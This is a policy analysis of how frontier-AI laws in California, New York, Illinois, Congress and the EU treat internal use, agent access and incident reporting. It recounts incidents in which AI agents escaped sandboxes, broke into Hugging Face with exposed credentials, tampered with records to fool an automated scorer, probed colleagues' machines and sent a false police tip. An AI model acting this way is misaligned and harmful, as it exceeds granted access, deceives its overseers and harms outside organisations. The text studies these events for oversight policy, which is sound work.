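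The focus on catastrophe also supports covering developers rather than deployers. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the danger comes from its abilities, and the developer is the right company to test for them. Politics mattered too, since a bill that covered every deployer might well have failed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, finds that modest bills close to industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed.

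The main weakness of this choice is that some of the catastrophes these laws describe depend on access, which the deployer often controls. A model can't steal money or attack a power company without a way into the relevant systems. A deployer's size is a poor guide to how much access it can give, since a five-person contractor may hold administrator passwords for a utility's whole network. The laws also count damage from one incident at a time, so if a thousand agents each destroyed $2 million of property in separate incidents, the damage would not qualify as a catastrophe under SB 53.

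The burden of reporting is a convincing reason not to demand frameworks and catastrophic risk assessments from ordinary deployers, but a much weaker reason to leave tools out of the developers' own reports. Many developers already describe their tools and default approvals in help pages, so adding this information to the transparency report would take little extra work.

### Federal bills that would override the states

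The state laws may not last in their present form. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". An order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override (pre-empt) one. Under its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also pre-empts rules that California cities and counties have made since 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

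Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, and required large developers to publish frameworks and safety reports and submit to audits by licensed organisations. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the draft would not override Illinois's new law, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that its wording could override all three frontier laws.

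The trade group NetChoice warned that audits and data sharing under the draft could expose trade secrets, while the Tech Oversight Project objected that it would replace states' minimum standards with a federal maximum. The Institute for Law & AI called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but argued that Congress should not pass it without narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

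In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a more focused bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's law as examples of what the bill would pre-empt. All frontier developers would instead publish a federal transparency report on a model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. This list, too, has no item for tools or permissions.

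The federal bill would handle the payment example better than SB 53 does. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as a new feature, that makes a catastrophic risk assessment necessary. A developer could therefore have to file a new report without retraining the model. The shopping assistant still probably wouldn't qualify, because purchases on customers' cards seem unlikely to cause $1 billion of damage in one incident. An agent connected to the system banks use to settle payments with one another might qualify. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write more exact criteria, and whether changes like these are covered would depend largely on whether the criteria mention access.

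The bill would also change which companies have the heavier duties. It would define a large frontier developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years. This would include a heavily funded laboratory with few customers, which California's revenue threshold excludes.

The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reports, so New York might be unable to add questions about tools to its developers' reports. But the bill would preserve state laws on how deployers and users employ AI, which may be its most important provision for access reporting. A state could still require hospitals or banks to list the systems their agents can enter, and as deployers they are best placed to provide that information.

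The FRONTIER Act was still before House committees in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). That month, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on a separate bill under negotiation in the Senate. That bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and override state AI laws. Its duties would apply only to developers of the most capable models. The negotiators had published no text, so it was unclear whether states could still regulate deployers.

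## What must be reported about AI used inside the companies that build it?

The state laws require a transparency report when a developer releases a model, but the developer's own employees may already have been using it for months. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), employees still had only limited access to it in July.

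An internal agent may work on the same code and computers that the company uses to build its next model. The company also fills four of the five roles described earlier: it trains the model, builds the agent, deploys it and employs the users. It therefore holds nearly all the records that would otherwise be split among several companies, which should make reporting easier. But no customer or separate agent builder can notice a problem, so outsiders depend almost entirely on what the company tells them.

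Use by a developer's own staff doesn't count as deployment under SB 53. A developer could therefore give every employee an unreleased agent that has permission to change the company's main code, without having to publish a transparency report on the model.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 addresses this gap mainly by requiring large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models. They must send it every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate to the office in writing. New York's and Illinois's laws also require confidential summaries about internal use.

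Cal OES receives only a summary of the assessment, and the California Legislature didn't specify what the summary must contain. A page stating that the company had judged the risk acceptable might be enough. A developer has to say so when it redacts a published document, but it can leave things out of a summary without disclosing that. SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk probably applies to these summaries too, though officials would struggle to spot a misleading one without the full assessment.

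The words "any assessment" cover only assessments the developer has made. Whether it must make one depends largely on its own frontier AI framework. In that framework, the developer must explain how it assesses and manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it reviews its assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. The developer chooses the method and decides what counts as extensive, but must then follow its framework.

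OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with SB 53, shows how much this discretion matters. It applies OpenAI's risk process to models released to outsiders and "in some cases internally", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight, but it doesn't specify which cases. The law gives circumvention as one example of an internal risk, while OpenAI's wording seems to make it the only one. An employee who used an unreleased model to attack a power company would also create a risk from internal use, even if the model followed every instruction. OpenAI may well assess such risks anyway under its separate Preparedness Framework, which it says can go beyond legal requirements. If it didn't, it would have no assessment of them to summarise for the state.

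The law doesn't define "internal use" either. Its definition of catastrophic risk lists "development, storage, use, or deployment" as separate activities, so a developer could argue that training and testing a model are not "use". That reading would exclude any assessment of risks from tests like the one at OpenAI in which the intrusion into Hugging Face began. A court might reject such a narrow reading, but until one rules, each developer has to decide for itself what counts as internal use.

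The schedule also gives developers considerable freedom. By 20 July 2026, OpenAI had seen its long-running model misbehave, suspended access, built new safeguards, restored limited access and run the model again for several weeks. Much or all of this could have happened between two quarterly filings. A developer may also choose a longer interval if it is "reasonable". SB 53 gives Cal OES no explicit power to reject that choice, although the attorney general could challenge it in court.

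None of the required contents covers what an AI agent can access. Suppose a developer gives an unreleased coding agent to 300 engineers in January and lets it start jobs on the company's computing clusters. The developer assesses the catastrophic risk in February, connects the agent to internal email in March and releases the model in August. Cal OES would receive a summary of the February assessment, which might mention the clusters. It would learn about the email connection only if the developer made a new assessment and chose to include that detail. The August transparency report would probably omit the connection because customers wouldn't receive it with the model.

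### Who can read the summaries

SB 53 treats these summaries more secretively than reports of critical safety incidents, the serious events that developers must report to the state:

| Question | Incident report from a developer | Internal-use summary |
|---|---|---|
| Must Cal OES review it? | Yes | The law sets no such duty |
| Does the law expressly let officials pass it on? | Yes, to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and relevant state agencies | No |
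| Does it contribute to a yearly report? | Yes, in anonymised and aggregated form from 2027 | No |
| Can the public obtain it under the state's public records law? | No | No |

Only Cal OES staff with "a specific need to know" may see reports about internal use. The California Legislature justified the secrecy by finding that these documents could contain information that would threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason not to publish a full risk assessment, but it doesn't explain why nobody has to review the summary or why there isn't even a yearly count of summaries.

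Employees can also give the state information. SB 53 protects staff who tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed that an internal agent could open every colleague's files might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law would still protect a report of lawbreaking.

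### How lawmakers removed public disclosure

An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers publicly disclose risk assessments for models they use internally. Lawmakers replaced this requirement with confidential summaries for Cal OES. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists this among the changes made to address opponents' concerns after the committee first approved the bill. Lawmakers also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

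The analysis doesn't identify who asked for the change on internal use. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and others opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported the bill. The amendments had appeared in print only late the week before, so any public debate about the change on internal use must have been short. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

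The committee made a strong case for reporting on internal use, arguing that the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release, while transparency reports cover only released models. It also quoted the governor's expert working group, which considered oversight of internal testing critical and noted that policies on internal deployment are common for other high-risk technologies.

Elsewhere the committee supported transparency reports by repeating the working group's comparison with tobacco companies, which hid their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. The comparison applies even better to internal use, because outsiders can test a released model but not one that never leaves the company. The developer's own assessment may then be the only evidence of what it knew.

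Public disclosure, however, might have led staff to write fewer internal assessments, or less candid ones, for fear that they would appear in newspapers and lawsuits. This is a serious argument for confidentiality, but the final law doesn't fully solve the problem. It covers "any assessment", so a company that looks less closely at its internal agents may still have less to report.

### What is known about compliance

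Developers file the summaries through a secure website, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, that also accepts incident reports. The California Department of Technology, which collects public comments on SB 53, also directs developers there. Neither agency's page gives the number of summaries or names the companies that have filed, and the law does not require such figures. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a company that has filed every quarter from one that has never filed.

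A lawsuit offers some indirect evidence. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging deceptive safety claims and a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The suit alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, 2026). In each alleged escape, an agent's effective access would have been wider than the access its testers had granted.

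Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, adds that the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigations. In the state's account, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders, and withheld the full range of incidents it knew about. OpenAI may contest these allegations, and Johnson doesn't mention SB 53 or any failure to file summaries. But the attorney general enforces SB 53, and more than ten months after it took effect, the office was still using subpoenas to find out what had happened inside OpenAI. Either the summaries didn't contain this information or the attorney general didn't have it in a usable form, and both are possible under the law.

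### The European Union's approach

The EU's AI Act also focuses mainly on release. Its duties for general-purpose models apply once a provider places a model on the EU market, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before that point. According to one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that precede the rules), a model shouldn't count as being on the market if the company that built it uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

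An unreleased agent that sorts a developer's internal documents would probably fall outside the model rules. An agent that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot is a harder case, because the company could describe the agent's work as internal while depending on it to provide the service. The recital doesn't define how much dependence makes a process essential.

Internal use receives more attention once a model is on the market. The Code of Practice calls for companies to update a model's report when the case for accepting its risks weakens, and OpenAI promises to do so in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. One example in the framework is a model whose "integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". Connecting a released model to the machines that train its successor could qualify. The transparency reports required by the state laws have no equivalent trigger.

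The trigger works only if someone at OpenAI recognises that a new connection has raised the risk. OpenAI also reviews every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed. An internal agent could gain access to many new systems in that time without becoming more capable, so OpenAI could miss the added access in its regular review unless it had already identified it under the first trigger.

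### Proposals for stronger reporting

The case for going further is that rules tied to a model's release can miss two dangers. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, could influence the models it helps to build before anyone outside the company has examined any of them. A company whose model is far more capable than anyone else's could also use it to gain power without the public noticing. Both dangers depend partly on what the model can access. A model that can change training code is more worrying than one that only answers questions about research, and a few executives with private use of a powerful agent are more dangerous if that agent can enter financial or government systems.

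The least demanding reform would be to specify what the summaries must contain. California could require developers to state which unreleased models employees use, what kinds of systems those models can access and what has changed since the last filing. It could also restore the parts lawmakers removed from SB 53. Independent auditors would be especially useful, because they could compare a developer's assessment with its records instead of relying on a summary.

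OpenAI has supported a different requirement. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument for safety of the kind used for aircraft and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that AI models are hard to analyse so rigorously.

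The main advantage of requiring a safety case is that a developer would have to justify the risk before training continued, whereas SB 53 lets it send a summary afterwards. To make a convincing argument, the developer would also have to show which networks and systems the model could reach. But outsiders would learn little from a safety case that stays inside the company, and it is unclear from the passage whether a government or the developer itself should impose the requirement.

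Companies have two strong objections to wider disclosure. The first is the security risk, which is also a reason not to list access in agent IDs and is greater for systems close to a model's weights. The second is trade secrecy, since details of an unreleased model's work could reveal a company's research plans or its lead over rivals.

Both objections are persuasive reasons not to publish a detailed inventory. They are much weaker reasons to withhold broad facts, such as whether an unreleased model can use the internet or change production code, and weaker still as reasons not to give a regulator more detail in confidence. Companies also reveal valuable information about unreleased models when it suits them. OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved a famous mathematical problem, and rivals probably learned more about its progress from that than they would have from a statement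 about network access. Security is a better argument for restricting who can read the filings than for leaving their contents undefined.

### What companies disclose voluntarily

In reporting its own problems, OpenAI has disclosed more about internal access than SB 53 requires. Its July article on the long-running model describes an internal test in which the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The model instead left its sandbox and posted them to a public GitHub repository. OpenAI paused internal use of the model after this and other unwanted actions that it hadn't anticipated in its earlier tests.

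To test its new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI reports that those they missed were of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model explored other machines in its user's part of the system, then tried and failed to enter machines belonging to other employees, with no good reason to do either. The employee's account gave the model more access than its task needed, much as the stray token did at PocketOS, though here a boundary between employees held.

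OpenAI probably had no legal duty to publish any of this, because no one died and nothing in the account suggests damage approaching $1 billion. The article is candid and useful in explaining how some failures happened, but OpenAI selected the examples. It doesn't give the number of employees who used the model, a list of the systems it could enter or the total number of unwanted actions, so readers can't judge how common the failures were.

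eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced tighter controls on sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems in August. The company acted after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. The change in permissions is hard to evaluate without knowing what they were before.

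OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, gives a fuller picture. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarises its division of a model's life into research, use by employees and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage:

| Stage | Access that OpenAI describes | What OpenAI checks |
|---|---|---|
| Research | No live internet during training; isolated computing environments and network barriers | Whether models can break through those barriers |
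| Use by employees | The internet and company systems | Before this stage, whether the model behaves as intended and monitors can detect unsafe actions |
| Public release | Depends on the product and the customer | Further safety tests and alerts from internal use, with some testing by outsiders |

A model trained without live internet access may be able to use both the internet and company systems once it passes an internal review, so the largest increase in access can come before the public has heard of the model. That review is the natural time to record what access the model receives, and OpenAI presumably already documents some of it. The public account doesn't make clear whether "company systems" means, for example, a shared calendar or the code that runs ChatGPT.

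According to EconoTimes, OpenAI monitors all internal AI use that involves tools. If it keeps those records, it could report how often internal agents change code, send messages or contact outside services, although this would show only the access agents used, not all the access they had. OpenAI also lets employees propose safety incidents for public disclosure, and its Safety Advisory Group considers disagreements. This gives employees a way to object when the company doesn't want to disclose an incident, but the decision stays within the company.

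OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November 2026, announces a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The pilot includes a secure workspace on OpenAI's premises, discussions with employees, and rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This is a promising answer to the security objection, because assessors can examine sensitive material without taking it away or publishing it. It will produce better information about access only if the assessors can see which credentials internal agents hold, as well as how the models behave in tests. OpenAI set up the pilot voluntarily, and other developers have no obligation to do the same.

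Surveys could make companies easier to compare if they covered the right topics. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, asked developers which safeguards they require when many employees use a frontier model. The options included keeping logs for at least 30 days, looking for unexpected attempts to act in the real world, and limiting who may use versions of a model without the usual restrictions. These questions are sensible, but they concern employees' access to models and company monitoring, and none of the listed safeguards limits which company systems a model can enter.

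### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and provides for outside auditors and standards for internal controls.

Illinois's audit duty, the first in any state law, doesn't begin until 2028, so the Accord could bring outside audits sooner. The commitments also apply to activity inside a company, whether or not it releases a model. An auditor could examine an unreleased agent that has worked on internal code for months, which no transparency report would cover.

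How much an audit reveals about agents' access will depend on the standards. "Internal controls" is a broad term that could cover the credentials and network connections that internal agents receive, or little more than a safety committee and written procedures. If the standards leave out access, an auditor could conclude that a company met them all without checking any agent's credentials.

The Accord is voluntary, so its effect depends on whether companies keep cooperating after an embarrassing audit finding. Its value to outsiders will also depend on who receives the findings. If only company executives receive a report, they might remove an agent's unnecessary access, but neither Cal OES nor the public would learn that the agent ever had it.

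## Who must be told when an agent misuses its access?

When an agent exceeds its authority, several people may need to know quickly: the owner of the system it entered, the maker of the software that failed to stop it, the police, and the officials who oversee its developer. The state laws on frontier AI require developers to tell public authorities about only a few very serious kinds of event, which the laws call critical safety incidents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and a California official later concluded that the event fell below the state's reporting threshold.

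### California's definition

The California Legislature included four classes of event in SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident:

| Class | What happens | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights without authority | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk becomes real | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
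| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" | None, but the manner must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk |

Every class except deception applies only after someone has been hurt or the damage is enormous. If someone stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would probably not have to report it unless the theft led to an injury. SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a wider definition that also covers weight thefts causing loss of property, so a broader reporting duty would have been easy to write. Neither chapter counts a fall in the value of a company's shares.

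No class of reportable incident mentions access, so an agent's use of a forgotten key to read a hospital's patient records would probably fit none of them unless the agent had also deceived its developer.

A frontier developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It may, but need not, amend its report as it learns more. The duty applies to every frontier developer, but only large ones face a civil penalty for failing to report.

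The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer could probably comply in two or three sentences, without naming the model, the organisation it affected or the credentials it used.

Members of the public can also file reports, so a company whose systems an agent had entered could file one itself. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. A victim may also know too little to show that an event qualifies. In its first notice of the July attack, quoted by the software developer Willison, Hugging Face said it still didn't know which language model was responsible.

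SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell an organisation that its agent has harmed it. Officials may share incident reports with other parts of government, but the law doesn't mention affected companies. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out. That duty falls on the victim, which first has to notice the breach.

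### Other laws

New York and Illinois copied California's definition word for word, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026). Both states chose shorter deadlines. New York's is 72 hours, based on a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York requires reports to contain the same four items as California does, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

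New York's "reasonable belief" standard may matter more than the number of days a company has to report. California's deadline runs from discovery, and a company could argue that it hadn't discovered a critical safety incident until it finished investigating. With agents, it can take weeks to establish which one did what and whether it was deceiving anyone. New York's wording makes it harder for a company to delay reporting until it is certain.

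The EU's AI Act has a much lower threshold. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These include the death of one person, serious harm to property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches and gives its signatories between two and 15 days to report, depending on the incident. Reports under the code should also contain far more detail, including the chain of events, the model's part in them, the root cause and any relevant data on near misses, in which an agent exceeds its authority without causing reportable harm.

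| Law | Events | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | The four classes | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Cal OES; for imminent danger, a suitable authority |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois's law, from 1 January 2027 | The same | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
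| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, for models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; two to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* confirms that Illinois developers must inform two offices. The EU separately requires providers of high-risk systems to report to national authorities, usually within 15 days. That requirement would cover an agent that screens job applicants but not most coding agents.

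American officials could get useful information from Europe. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act lets European authorities share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. A California agency could then learn from those authorities about an incident at a nearby company.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full abilities, and had tried to isolate them from the internet. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, now a public model, also took part.

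| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team notices some of the activity around this time |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to unexpected agent activity in an ExploitGym test | The responders, who advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI's responders; the software's maker hears about the flaw the next day |
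| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detects an attack; OpenAI is unaware of its own role |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the tests | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
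| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports | The public |

For several days, each company knew something the other needed. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among their agents' files and asked about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with the attack, and its investigators had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers. If OpenAI had told anyone outside the company about its agents' earlier behaviour, Hugging Face might have known whom to ask.

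OpenAI did promptly tell the software's maker about the flaw that agents had exploited, which is a well-established custom among security teams. No similar custom existed for telling outsiders that agents had begun to leave their test environment, and the leaders responsible for OpenAI's response hadn't yet understood how important the agents' communication with one another was.

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other evaluations. It promised to notify the owners of the services, which SB 53 didn't require. The update doesn't mention contacting the account holders.

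Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compares two reports published on 26 August: a 37-page report by OpenAI and a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. The second is valuable because OpenAI gave the investigators material that outsiders rarely see, about 1,300 records of agents' work, including their reasoning. But nearly all the records came from 7 to 13 July, and the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. METR and Redwood therefore couldn't judge the decision on 27 June to let the test continue.

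### Did OpenAI have to report it?

The weights class doesn't apply. None of these accounts describes stolen or altered weights, and nobody suffered a physical injury.

The agents carried out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and escaped their developer's control. SB 53 lists both among the types of conduct that can lead to a catastrophe, but the known damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold for one.

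OpenAI also seems to have lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, since they attacked another company for days without OpenAI knowing. But the law's loss-of-control category requires death or bodily injury, so it doesn't apply either.

The deception class is harder to rule out. KQED reported that developers must tell the state only about incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. That leaves out the deception class, which can require a report even when nobody has been hurt.

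When Arnold and Llerena analysed the case in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The August reports answered much of that question. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents tampered with records to fool an automated scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The tampering could well count as deception "against the frontier developer", because the law doesn't require the model to target a person. OpenAI could argue that the agents were just cheating on a test, but the scorer was OpenAI's, and developers rely on automated tools to know what their models have done.

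SB 53 excludes only a safety evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means using deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. ExploitGym, the evaluation OpenAI was running, was meant to test whether a model could exploit flaws in the software assigned to it, so KQED overstated the exclusion when it reported that SB 53 expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena also consider the exclusion arguably inapplicable, because to their knowledge OpenAI hadn't designed the test to produce an attack on a real company.

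Another test described by KQED shows when the exclusion would be more likely to apply. A researcher asked an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from a sealed-off computer and get a message out. The model did so, then went beyond what was asked and found a way to the wider internet. If it had deceived Anthropic to escape, the exclusion might well cover the escape the researcher had requested, but it would be harder to apply to the internet access.

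OpenAI could respond that a developer who runs a hacking test with reduced safeguards is inviting the model to get around controls of every kind. If a court accepted that, almost anything a model did during a cybersecurity test would be exempt, including an attack on a bank. This would defeat much of the purpose of the deception class, because developers deliberately run capable models with fewer restrictions in these tests. The exclusion wouldn't cover the unauthorised internet access in May, which happened during training, although that event would count only if it involved deception.

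The requirement of a "materially increased catastrophic risk" provides a better argument against a duty to report. Arnold and Llerena consider it the hardest requirement to satisfy, because the harm to Hugging Face fell far short of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. Part of the wording also favours OpenAI, because the model must use deception "in a manner that" demonstrates the higher risk. The tampering was aimed at a test score, while the danger came mainly from the agents' ability to break into other systems.

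OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. It concludes that without proper safeguards, capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. OpenAI could not easily describe the incident that way and also maintain that it showed no material increase in risk. OpenAI therefore arguably had a duty to report, but a court could reasonably have found that it did not. The catastrophic-risk requirement would be a much sounder basis for that finding than the exclusion for evaluations.

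The uncertainty is a fault in the law. To know whether it must report an event, a developer must first decide whether the event demonstrates greater catastrophic risk, though the report is meant to help officials make that judgement. Arnold and Llerena make the same objection and would not make deception or loss of control a condition of reporting.

### What is known about a filing

California officials treated the question as settled before the August reports appeared. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that SB 53 isn't meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the deception class didn't apply.

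No public source shows that OpenAI filed a report under SB 53. If it did, a public records request wouldn't reveal it. KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but it's unclear whether those included Cal OES. The office's annual reports, which begin in 2027, would not include an event that nobody reported.

If OpenAI had a duty to report and discovered the incident on 20 July, the deadline was 4 August. Its public statement of 21 July came two weeks before that and already contained more than California's form requires. The victim and the public were therefore better informed than the law would have required, but only because OpenAI chose to inform them.

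Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Her doubt is understandable because the state publishes little about filings. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. OpenAI opposed that bill but now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

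### A false tip to the police

An agent can also misuse access that is open to anyone. Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

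In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

SB 53 almost certainly didn't require a report. Nobody was hurt, and nothing in the account suggests that the model deceived Anthropic or showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Also, Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models, so this one may not have been trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model.

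A shorter deadline for telling the state wouldn't have helped much either, because it is counted from when the company discovers the event. The same problem arose at OpenAI, where six days passed between the end of the main attack on Hugging Face and the alert that led to its discovery. Companies that don't check what their agents have done can meet a 72-hour deadline and still report an event months after it happened.

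The police most needed to know about the tip, because they might have spent time on a false lead. For an incident like this, a duty to inform the affected organisation would do more good than a duty to inform a state emergency office. It would also be easy to meet, since a short message with the date, the content of the tip and the fact that an AI model wrote it would have been enough.

Other incidents suggest that the false tip wasn't isolated. Mission Local reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' production systems. It also cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover any of these incidents. The German case is the most worrying for a system that depends on voluntary disclosure, because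 the public learned of it from journalists.

### What a report should say about access

Public incident databases collect what journalists and companies have already published. This makes them useful for finding patterns, but they often lack the detail needed to prevent a repeat. For example, of the two entries on PocketOS, the OECD's summary attributed the deletion to a misread task, while the news report in the AI Incident Database mentioned the stray token.

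*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a way to connect these explanations. It separates three kinds of cause: those in the system itself, such as its training; those in its surroundings, such as a malicious instruction on a web page; and errors in how the agent understood or reasoned about its task. At PocketOS, the misread task was an error of understanding, and the readable token was part of the surroundings. A company that heard only about the misreading might ask for a better model, but if it also knew about the token, it would promptly search its own files for keys.

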